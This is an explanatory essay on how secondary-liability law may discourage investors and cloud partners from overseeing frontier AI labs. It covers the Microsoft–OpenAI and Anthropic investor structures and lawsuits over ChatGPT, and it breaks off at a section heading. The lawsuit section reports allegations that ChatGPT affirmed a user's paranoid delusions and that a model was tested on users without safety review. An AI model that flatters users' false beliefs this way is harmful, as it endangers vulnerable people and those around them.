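# Secondary liability and the incentive for investors and cloud partners not to oversee frontier AI labs

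## Why a right to oversee can make an investor liable

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. An employer may have to pay for a crash that its driver caused, and a concert hall owner may have to pay for songs that a visiting band performed without permission. American courts apply the idea through several doctrines, and under some of them liability depends on whether the second party could have stopped the wrong and whether it profited from it. This matters for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of their money comes from strategic investors, which own part of a lab and also do business with it. Many of these investors are also cloud partners, which supply the computing power on which the lab trains or runs its models. Such a company hopes to profit from the lab, and whether it can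 also stop the lab from doing something depends largely on the rights it negotiates.

Suppose one of these investors is negotiating a new funding round, and the lab offers it a contractual right to inspect each new model's safety tests and delay a release that looks unsafe. The investor's engineers want this oversight right, but its lawyers advise against taking it. They say a mere shareholder can normally lose only what it invested. An investor that holds the right has the power to stop a dangerous release, and after a disaster it may be the only party with enough money to be worth suing. Their concern has some basis, since plaintiffs have already sued Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and cloud partner, over ChatGPT. If their advice is sound, liability law, which exists partly to prevent harm, gives the investor a reason to refuse a power it could use to prevent harm.

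### Whose wrong it is, and who answers for it

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a case in which a lab might face it. Researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the lab's containment and damages computers worldwide. If the lab failed to take reasonable care, it was negligent and owes damages to the people it harmed, but its shareholders ordinarily do not.

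Limited liability ordinarily protects a lab's investors. Cooley GO's *Corporate Veil* explains that stockholders risk only the money they put into a corporation, and that fewer people would invest if they had to worry about the corporation's obligations. A court can disregard the separation between a corporation and its stockholders, or "pierce the corporate veil", if they use the corporation to commit fraud or promote injustice, but buying shares in a careless lab ordinarily does neither.

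But limited liability protects a shareholder only as a shareholder. MGM Law's *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* quotes Delaware's corporation statute, which makes an exception for stockholders who are liable "by reason of their own conduct or acts", and the Vermont General Assembly's *Liability of shareholders* uses nearly the same words. The synopsis of a Delaware bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB236*, gives wrongful conduct towards a third person as an example and includes a stockholder's omissions as well as its acts. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for polluted sites in United States v. Bestfoods (1998). According to Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, the Court held that a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's pollution only if a court can pierce the corporate veil or if the parent itself operated the polluting facility; running the subsidiary is not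 enough. An investor that reads the safety tests and approves the release has done a good deal more that someone could sue it for than an investor that only holds shares.

Vicarious liability rests on the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, most often employment, and requires no fault by the defendant. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) defines it as a business's liability for a wrong by its agent that the business did not order, authorize or encourage. In copyright law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a defendant is vicariously liable if it profits directly from someone else's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it does not know of the particular infringement. The defendant is liable for "declining to exercise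 a right to stop or limit it", so a company with no such right is not liable on this ground.

Contributory liability, also chiefly a copyright doctrine, requires a guilty state of mind. Lower courts used to impose it on anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court confined it to defendants who intend the infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the defendant induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it.

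Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving substantial help to another's wrong, and it applies well beyond copyright. The Supreme Court restated its limits in June 2025, when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached Mexican drug cartels. Justice Kagan's opinion for a unanimous Court, reprinted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), holds that the doctrine "usually requires misfeasance rather than nonfeasance", meaning wrongful action rather than a failure to act. Kagan illustrated this with two precedents. In Direct Sales (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, though an average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy was an accomplice, since it gave the doctor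 special discounts and pressed for more orders even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it about lawbreaking customers. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), victims of a terrorist attack alleged that social-media companies knew ISIS was recruiting on their platforms and failed to remove it. The companies were not accomplices, because they had at most "stood back and watched", even if they could have done more.

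The Court left open the possibility that a defendant's failure to act may count against it if it had an independent duty to act. A plaintiff could argue that an investor acquired such a duty by taking on the review of safety tests. An investor that took on nothing would be much safer from this argument, in a position close to that of the social-media companies. The law firm Akerman similarly observes that when companies that provide AI tools face vicarious claims over what users do with them, a lack of practical oversight may weaken the control element. Investors are one step further removed from users than providers are, so they can more easily avoid practical oversight.

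### The lab that cannot pay

None of this would matter much if labs could pay for all the harm they caused. Sykes explains that when a business and its agent can both pay any judgment in full, and can easily agree on who will bear the cost of lawsuits, it hardly matters which of them the law holds liable first. If the business is liable, the agent can promise to reimburse it, and if the agent is liable, the business can promise to cover the bill. It matters more when the agent may be insolvent, because a promise of reimbursement from a bankrupt company is worth little, and the victims lose, and the enterprise saves, whatever the agent cannot pay.

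*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects safety. A party is judgment-proof, in Shavell's sense, when it cannot pay all it owes. Let x be the cost of the care it takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. But a party with assets y smaller than L can lose only y, so if it is risk-neutral, it minimizes x + p(x)y and takes too little care, or none at all if y is small enough. Someone with $30,000 who faces possible liability of $100,000 behaves as if the liability were $30,000. A $500 precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point would prevent $1,000 in expected harm but save this person only $300, so someone minimizing their own expected costs would skip it.

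The shortfall is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant was careful. Under negligence, a party that takes proper care avoids liability entirely, so care may be worthwhile even for a party that could not pay damages in full, whereas under strict liability care only makes having to pay less likely. Shavell also found that compulsory insurance restores the incentive to take care only where insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Where they cannot, a fully insured company may take less care than an uninsured one that stands to lose everything it has.

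The theory fits frontier AI well. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that because a lab cannot pay more in damages than it has, tort law gives it no financial reason to guard properly against harms larger than its capitalization. They conclude that regulation must supplement liability. They leave the liability of cloud providers to later work, but one remedy Shavell lists is to make a second party liable as well. He argues that extending liability to someone connected with the injurer will reduce risk to the degree that this party has assets of its own at stake and can control what the injurer does.

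Sykes adds a reason why control depends on observation. A business that can easily observe its agent's precautions can order better ones and withhold payment if the agent disobeys. A business that sees only whether an accident happened must rely on rewards and penalties tied to the accident, and penalties do not deter an agent with no money. An investor that can read a lab's test results is like the first business, while one that learns of the tests from the news is like the second.

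Kraakman (1986), writing about enforcement in *Gatekeepers*, defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. An accountant can refuse to certify a fraudulent company's books, for example, and a cloud partner can refuse to supply computing power if its contract permits. Plaintiffs' lawyers have a simpler motive for looking past the company that did the damage. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2003) writes that one common reason for suing a parent corporation is that it often has more money than its subsidiary.

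There is a respectable case for holding a wealthy party liable for harm it could have prevented, but its weakness is that it assumes the party's control is fixed. An employer can hire contractors instead of employees, and Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that the law encourages it to do so. An organization is vicariously liable for its employees' torts but generally not for those of independent contractors. This discourages it from asserting direct control over the people who work for it, even where control would be an efficient way to make them careful. It may even prefer contractors who are judgment-proof. Arlen and MacLeod were writing about organizations and the people they hire, but their reasoning extends fairly easily to investors, because a shareholder starts out in the protected position and has to sign an agreement to leave it.

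### A worked example

Invented figures can show how the incentive works and how strong it has to be. Suppose a lab's next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, which the investor can reduce to 1% by spending $20 million on oversight. A disaster would do $20 billion of damage to outsiders and cut the value of the investor's stake by $10 billion. A court will hold the investor liable in 5% of disasters if it has no right to oversee the lab, and in 60% if it has the right, whether or not it used that right. The lab has no money left after a disaster, so an investor that loses in court pays the whole $20 billion.

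| The investor's choice | Chance of disaster | Expected loss on the stake | Expected damages | Cost of oversight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the right | 2% | $200 million | $20 million | none | $220 million |
| Takes the right and uses it | 1% | $100 million | $120 million | $20 million | $240 million |
| Takes the right and leaves it unused | 2% | $200 million | $240 million | none | $440 million |

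The damages column shows $20 billion multiplied by the chance that the investor has to pay it. Without the right to oversee, there is a 2% chance of a disaster and a 5% chance that the investor is then held liable, so its expected damages are $20 million. With the right, those chances are 1% and 60%, so its expected damages are $120 million. Oversight halves the chance of a disaster but multiplies the investor's expected damages by six. The investor saves $100 million on its stake, spends $20 million on inspectors and takes on another $100 million of expected damages. That leaves it $20 million worse off, so it declines the right, even though oversight would have prevented $200 million of expected harm to other people, ten times the cost of the inspectors.

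In general terms, let p₀ and p₁ be the chance of a disaster without and with oversight, q₀ and q₁ the chance that a court then holds the investor liable, D the damages, S the loss on the stake and c the cost of oversight. The investor declines when

c + (p₁q₁ − p₀q₀)D > (p₀ − p₁)S.

The left side is what oversight costs the investor in inspectors and extra liability, and the right side is what it saves on the investor's stake. The harm that oversight prevents to outsiders enters only through the damages the investor expects to pay.

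The investor breaks even when taking the right to oversee brings a 50% chance of liability. Expected damages are then $100 million, and the total is $220 million whether it takes the right or declines it. Below 50%, it takes the right. It would also take the right if that chance stayed at 60% but the chance of liability without the right rose above 10%, because declining would then cost more than $240 million. The refusal depends on the gap between the two chances much more than on how severe the law is overall. The investor would take the right if both chances were 5% or if both were 60%. A legislature that wanted more oversight could therefore narrow the gap by protecting investors who oversee, through a safe harbour (a rule that shields those who meet stated conditions), or by making investors who don't oversee more likely to be held liable.

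The last row of the table covers an investor that already holds the right and cannot give it up. Using the right would cost it $240 million and not using it would cost $440 million, so it uses the right. The rule thus discourages investors from acquiring an oversight right but strongly encourages those that have one to use it. Akerman's advice to AI providers fits this pattern. The firm notes that a lack of oversight may weaken a plaintiff's case, but still recommends filtering, monitoring and other active measures. A provider that can suspend its users and adjust its model already has control and can hardly deny it, so its best course is to use that control well. An investor that is still negotiating can choose the cheaper option of never acquiring that control, and one whose contract lets it surrender the right can return to $220 million by doing so.

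This result depends on liability following from possession of the right, as it largely does in vicarious copyright claims. Where liability follows from use, as with the parent company that operates a polluting facility, the investor is discouraged from using the right instead of from holding it. Suppose that an investor that holds the right but never uses it faces only the 5% chance. Holding the right unused then costs $220 million, the same as not having it, while using it costs $240 million, so the investor will accept the right but not use it. For outsiders, that is no better than a refusal, and it may be worse if the right's existence reassures them that somebody is checking.

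A bigger stake can reverse the result. If a disaster would take $30 billion off the investor's holding instead of $10 billion, declining the right costs $620 million ($600 million on the stake and $20 million in damages). Taking the right and using it costs $440 million ($300 million on the stake, $120 million in damages and $20 million for oversight). The investor is now better off with the right despite the higher damages, as it would be for any stake loss above $12 billion. An investor with enough money in the lab has its own reasons to keep it safe, so liability is most likely to deter those with moderate holdings and large assets elsewhere.

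### What the example leaves out

The 5% and the 60% are the least certain figures. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law in 2024 on the liability of companies developing general-purpose frontier models, let alone of their shareholders, so an investor's lawyers would be guessing. The example also assumes that overseeing well does not reduce the investor's chance of being held liable. Under a fault-based standard, a diligent investor might escape liability, as Shavell's careful injurer does under negligence, and its chance of paying could fall well below 50%. A careless investor might face a chance above 60%.

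The investor's decision also depends on how much it would have to pay if it lost in court. It would take the right if that amount were less than $16 billion, either because the lab could pay the rest or because the investor's own assets ran out. Judgment-proof investors therefore risk less by overseeing than rich ones do. This is a problem for the theory, because it depends on rich investors as the second payers. The lab can't easily remove the investor's risk by promising to reimburse it, because the lab would owe the money when it was least able to pay.

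Risk aversion probably strengthens the lawyers' case. The example assumes that the investor cares only about the average outcome. A board of directors may care more about the worst case, in which the stake collapses and the company also pays $20 billion. Oversight halves the chance of a disaster, but it raises the chance of this worst case from one in a thousand to six in a thousand. Insurance might reduce the loss if an insurer were willing to sell a policy that large.

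Other considerations could make an investor more or less willing to take an oversight right. The right can bring commercial information and influence that the investor values for reasons unrelated to safety, but a delayed release can cost it revenue. If a lab has several investors, each may hope that another will do the inspecting. The example also assumes that oversight halves the chance of disaster, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. If oversight had cut the chance to 0.9% instead of 1%, the investor's total would have been $218 million, and it would have taken the right.

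## What oversight Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have over the labs they fund

The lab in the worked example offered its investor a right to inspect safety tests and delay a release. Real investors seem to have little power of this kind. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own large parts of OpenAI or Anthropic, but public documents show them with few or no votes, no board seats and no general power to stop a release. They still have influence beyond their formal rights because they supply computing power and a great deal of money.

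The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, examined three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its technology staff counted more than $20 billion of investment in them. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on the deals. The cloud companies had received equity, a share of revenue, and "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs considers the report more detailed than earlier public information because it draws on internal documents that the FTC made the companies hand over.

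The consultation and exclusivity rights that the FTC describes give investors different powers. A lab that has to consult its investor can still ignore the advice. An exclusivity clause restricts where a lab buys computing power or sells its models, but it doesn't give the investor access to the lab's safety tests.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, has published a much fuller account of one partnership. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) traces Microsoft's rights back to its first investment, $1 billion in July 2019. The agreement that year gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. A 2021 agreement kept the right, but Microsoft never used it. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion under agreements that gave it no right to appoint a director.

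Microsoft's voting rights under the 2023 agreements mostly covered matters that affect the value of any financial investor's stake. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company's strategy and daily management. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources among research, safety work and commercial products.

Microsoft's formal position entitled it to little when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023. The board did not consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and gave it less than an hour's notice before announcing the decision. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him. Most of the staff threatened to follow him, and four days after the dismissal OpenAI announced his return. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have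 come back without Microsoft's support. But it considered Microsoft influential rather than the driver of events, because OpenAI's own staff and executives had organized much of the pressure.

In December 2023 Microsoft obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. It gave up that right in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. By then the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had been investigating the partnership for seven months.

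Microsoft had other ways to influence OpenAI. For years it was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, and the CMA found that this let it put significant pressure on the lab. It also had an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI needed its consent for certain commercial activities, which the CMA redacted in the published decision. During the inquiry, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft used them as leverage.

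In one of the CMA's examples, OpenAI approached Microsoft in early 2023 about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple, raise money from new investors and develop models independently. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, but that Microsoft could not determine that policy.

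This evidence is of limited use for judging safety oversight. The CMA was investigating whether Microsoft could steer OpenAI's business, so it had no particular reason to look for cases in which Microsoft inspected a model or asked for a delay. Microsoft and OpenAI did have a joint safety board, which comes up in the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI has since weakened. In January 2025 it stopped being the exclusive supplier of most new computing capacity and instead got a right of first refusal, so OpenAI must offer it the business before going elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after this recapitalization, while the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board.

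The terms OpenAI announced at the time include one outside check. If OpenAI declares that it has built artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can), a panel of independent experts must verify the claim. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on that declaration, so the panel protects a commercial interest. A system that the panel verifies as AGI could still be unsafe to release. Under a further amendment OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft remains the lab's primary cloud partner and gets its products first, but both companies have more freedom to work with others.

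### Amazon, Google and Nvidia at Anthropic

Anthropic's investors lack power under its share structure. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
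| N | Primarily strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which give them no ordinary votes. Anthropic expected the two to own a combined 28.4% of the company after its share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The sale went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Because of the sale, the investors may also worry about securities law.

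Votes would not have given Amazon and Google much power over Anthropic anyway. All the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, and the founders' single share carries the rest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That share disappears only after fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect most of the directors, although Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Amazon and Google could not overrule the trust or the founders, even if they voted as a bloc.

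Google's contract also caps its stake at 15%, and it holds roughly 14%, according to court documents cited by Fortune (2026). EconoTimes reports that if a planned purchase would take Google past an agreed threshold, it can buy fewer shares and provide the rest of the money through a note, a form of debt.

Investors can still influence a lab by attaching conditions to their money, but the known conditions in these deals concern growth. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $30 billion dependent on milestones. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examined the contracts and found that they tie Google's funding to revenue targets and Amazon's to units of computing capacity. An investor that pays more when revenue rises gives the lab a reason to release models sooner. The contracts may contain other conditions, since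 the companies blacked out large parts of them.

Anthropic also depends on its partners for business. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon has invested $18 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Such a partner might influence Anthropic by hinting that it could promote a rival's models instead.

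The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. It concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It closed the Amazon case without deciding how much influence Amazon had, because the partnership did not meet the size tests for a merger review.

Microsoft and Nvidia became investors in Anthropic in late 2025, committing $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Nvidia had also joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. Because Nvidia mainly sells chips, its leverage differs from a cloud partner's. It can refuse or delay further sales to a lab, but it has no obvious way to switch off chips already running in somebody else's data center.

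A cloud partner may be able to cut off a lab, depending on their service contract. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use creates a security risk for others or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon used its standard terms to suspend the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent content. But a frontier lab negotiates its own contract, and the most important terms are often secret. Amazon would also hesitate to cut off a customer that has promised it $110 billion.

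Still, Amazon used the suspension clause to reserve a power to stop harm, partly because of liability, whereas the lawyers in the opening example wanted their client to refuse such a power. Unlike that client, Amazon runs the servers, so it has control whatever its contract says, as do the AI providers that Akerman advises.

### Whether liability is the reason

There is good evidence that these investors have few formal rights, but much less evidence about why. None of the public accounts above gives liability as the reason. The CMA reviewed both companies' internal documents, and its decision does not mention fear of lawsuits as a motive. But the CMA was investigating competition, and it removed many passages from the published text. Companies also get their legal advice in confidence. Liability could therefore have mattered a good deal without appearing in these documents, so judging its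 role depends partly on how well the other explanations fit.

Merger control, the review of deals that might reduce competition, may also discourage investors from seeking oversight rights. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal when an investor gains material influence over a company's policy, which is well short of control. The CMA considers votes, board representation, contractual vetoes and commercial dependence. A right to delay a model's release is a veto over what a lab sells and when, so it could count towards material influence even if the investor meant to use it only for safety. The European Union's merger rules set a higher threshold, "decisive influence", and in 2024 the European Commission decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not meet it.

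On February 1, 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its partnership with OpenAI, around the time it entered the agreements that gave it no right to appoint a director. It gave up its board observer in the middle of the CMA's investigation. Together, these facts show that Microsoft was thinking about merger control when its rights changed, though neither proves a motive.

In the CMA's investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. This helped its case, because the CMA had run out of time to challenge the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 and could act only if that influence had since grown into control. But the acknowledgment could help a plaintiff prove that Microsoft had power over OpenAI, so a company worried mainly about secondary liability would have been reluctant to put it on the record. Microsoft's lawyers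 may have thought the risk small, since influence over commercial policy is not the same as an ability to stop a particular wrong. Even so, Microsoft gave merger control priority over secondary liability.

Merger control is less useful for explaining why Microsoft went three and a half years without using its right to appoint a director. The CMA's staff saw no need to investigate the investment in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. Liability for ChatGPT does not explain it either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, two months before the right ended. Perhaps Microsoft thought that one seat on a nonprofit's board was not worth much, or that it could learn what it needed by talking to OpenAI's executives.

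American antitrust law gives investors further reasons to stay passive. Anyone making a large purchase of voting shares must usually notify the government and wait before completing it. The law exempts investors who will hold no more than 10% of the voting shares and do not intend to take part in basic business decisions. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic would be too large to qualify if their shares carried votes, but buying non-voting shares requires no notice. Federal law also generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing corporations, and all three cloud companies develop their own AI models. The FTC's report created no new restrictions, and *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

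One detail of Anthropic's share structure fits this explanation. A Class N share generally becomes a voting share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so whether the share carries a vote depends on who owns it. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid antitrust trouble or to prevent Anthropic's competitors from voting on its affairs. It would also make sense if Amazon and Google feared being sued, since they have more money to lose than most potential buyers of their shares. We can't infer from the conversion rule which of these concerns led to it.

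Accounting rules are a weaker explanation. A company that controls another must generally consolidate it, which means including all of the other company's revenue, costs and debts in its own accounts. An investor with significant influence, which accountants usually presume at 20% of the votes, must report its share of the other company's profits and losses. An investor might well want to avoid reporting a lab's losses, but Microsoft has reported its share of OpenAI's for years and kept its influence. A right to read safety tests would not normally require consolidation.

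The labs' bargaining power is a simpler explanation, and the history of Microsoft's rights supports it. OpenAI granted Microsoft the right to a director in 2019, when it was taking Microsoft's first billion dollars. The agreements of January 2023, made just after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, no longer included that right. By 2026 Anthropic could raise money from four of the world's largest technology companies, and Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand even before its shares went on sale, so it did not need to offer any investor a veto. Anthropic says it created its trust so that "financially disinterested trustees" would help it balance profit against its public purpose, and an investor's veto would work against that.

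Anthropic's wealth also weakens the liability explanation. It could pay the $20 billion of damages in the worked example several times over, so a plaintiff would have less reason to pursue Amazon or Google. That would change if the harm were much larger or if Anthropic ran out of cash, which is possible because Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google build their own models and employ people who can interpret a safety test, so lack of expertise explains very little of any gap in their oversight of the labs they fund. It might explain why a venture capital fund does not ask to see a lab's safety tests.

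An investor acting mainly on fear of liability would avoid information as well as control, which most of these explanations do not predict. Merger control and accounting rules mainly concern an investor's power over a company, so they give it little reason to refuse a right simply to read test results. In a lawsuit for aiding and abetting, however, a plaintiff must prove knowledge, among other things, and an investor that reads an alarming report and does nothing will look worse in court than one that never saw it.

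Microsoft sought information about OpenAI rather than avoiding it. It negotiated an agreement requiring OpenAI to disclose certain information to it, its executives were in regular contact with OpenAI's, and it obtained a board observer seat. Most of this probably served its commercial interest in OpenAI's technology. Microsoft may have worried that knowing too much could expose it to liability and decided that the information was worth the risk.

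The best evidence for the liability explanation would be a draft contract in which the investor crossed out a lab's offer of safety inspections, or a memo advising a board to refuse them. The CMA's published findings contain neither. The timing of Google's investments is some evidence against the explanation. Google made its latest commitment to Anthropic after families had begun suing over chatbots, but its earlier shares already had no votes, so the lawsuits cannot be why Google lacks voting rights. They could still affect what Google and the others ask for next.

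## The lawsuits against Microsoft over ChatGPT and against Google over Character.AI

Plaintiffs have begun to sue the companies behind AI developers as well as the developers themselves. In California, the estate of a woman whose son killed her is suing Microsoft and OpenAI, and so is a woman who had a psychotic break after prolonged use of ChatGPT. In Florida, the mother of a boy who killed himself sued Google and Character.AI, a chatbot start-up whose founders had worked at Google. None of these cases has produced a trial verdict on whether Microsoft or Google must pay for harm a chatbot caused.

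The plaintiffs accuse the partners of different things. The table also includes Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's corporate structure and one case in which the plaintiff chose not to sue Microsoft.

| Case | Partner or investors sued | What the plaintiff says they did |
|---|---|---|
| Adams estate (December 2025) | Microsoft and unnamed investors | Microsoft approved a ChatGPT model knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short |
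| Chesterton (March 2026) | Microsoft and ten unnamed investors | Microsoft and OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards |
| Raine (amended complaint) | Ten unnamed investors | They pressed OpenAI to release the model sooner |
| Carrier (June 2026) | None | Microsoft supplied money and computing power, but the plaintiff does not sue it |
| Musk (2024) | Microsoft | It helped OpenAI's leaders break a commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit |
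| Garcia (October 2024) | Google | It supplied part of Character.AI's product and helped the company while knowing the dangers |

### The safety board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft did accept one kind of safety oversight, which it described in a paper for the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a review process under a joint Deployment Safety Board. Any model that reached an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before its first release or before either company built it into a product.

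For each review, staff from both companies documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Their methods included adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The board also examined the model's capabilities. By late 2023 it had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then did a second safety review of its own before putting a model into its products.

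This is close to the right to inspect safety tests that the lab offered its investor in the opening example. Whether Microsoft also had a right to delay a release is less clear. Its description of the board covers thresholds, documents and reviews, but mentions no veto. If OpenAI could release a model over Microsoft's objection, the board gave Microsoft information but little control. A plaintiff would care most about the information when suing for aiding and abetting, and about the control when relying on vicarious liability.

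In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test involved any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some of the results had come from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

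In a lawsuit, Microsoft could cite the episode as evidence that the board was a loose arrangement that neither company could enforce against the other, while a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that Microsoft treated safety review as optional. If the test in India had hurt someone, skipping the review would not have protected Microsoft, which would have had to answer for its own conduct because it put the model in front of users.

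### The Adams estate's claims

The police and the state medical examiner established that on August 3, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Soelberg had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot told him that he was not mentally ill and agreed that people were conspiring against him. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) note in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* that none of the public conversations were about killing his mother or himself.

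First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT turned Soelberg against his mother, for instance by telling him that the printer in her office was a surveillance device and that she knew about it. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes the bank as saying the chatbot "put a target on the back" of his mother. The defendants are OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and 20 OpenAI employees and investors whom the bank has not yet named. According to Collins and colleagues, it was the first wrongful-death suit over an AI chatbot to target Microsoft, and the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

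Soelberg was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default until August 2025. The bank alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to release the model a day before a competing Google product, and that Altman overrode the safety team's objections.

The case against Microsoft starts from its part in that release. The bank alleges that Microsoft reviewed GPT-4o and signed off on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Collins and colleagues quote the allegation that Microsoft did so "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". Insurance Journal quotes the bank's further claim that Microsoft "directly benefited from GPT-4o's commercialization" and is therefore liable for foreseeable harm from a model it "endorsed and helped bring to market".

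The press accounts do not identify who at Microsoft approved the model, the meeting where this happened or the test results that Microsoft saw. The most likely place for the approval is the Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review new models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which describes the model's testing and risks, thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment". This is some public evidence that Microsoft took part in the release, and it makes it hard for the company to say that it had nothing to do with it. It does not establish that Microsoft's staff could have stopped the release or knew about any cuts in testing.

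OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of mental distress, but it did not address the merits. Microsoft declined to comment when the bank sued.

Even if Microsoft did approve GPT-4o in May 2024, the bank must still connect that approval to a killing 15 months later, after OpenAI had repeatedly changed the model. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), another case over GPT-4o, alleges that the chatbot at first responded appropriately when a young woman mentioned suicide, and that later updates made it dangerous to her. It singles out an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew within about a week because it made the chatbot too agreeable. Microsoft could argue that it reviewed an earlier, safer version. But the bank traces the main defects to the original release, when OpenAI allegedly stopped instructing ChatGPT to challenge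 users' false beliefs. Who is right may depend on whether later updates also went to the board.

### Why the bank mentions Microsoft's profits

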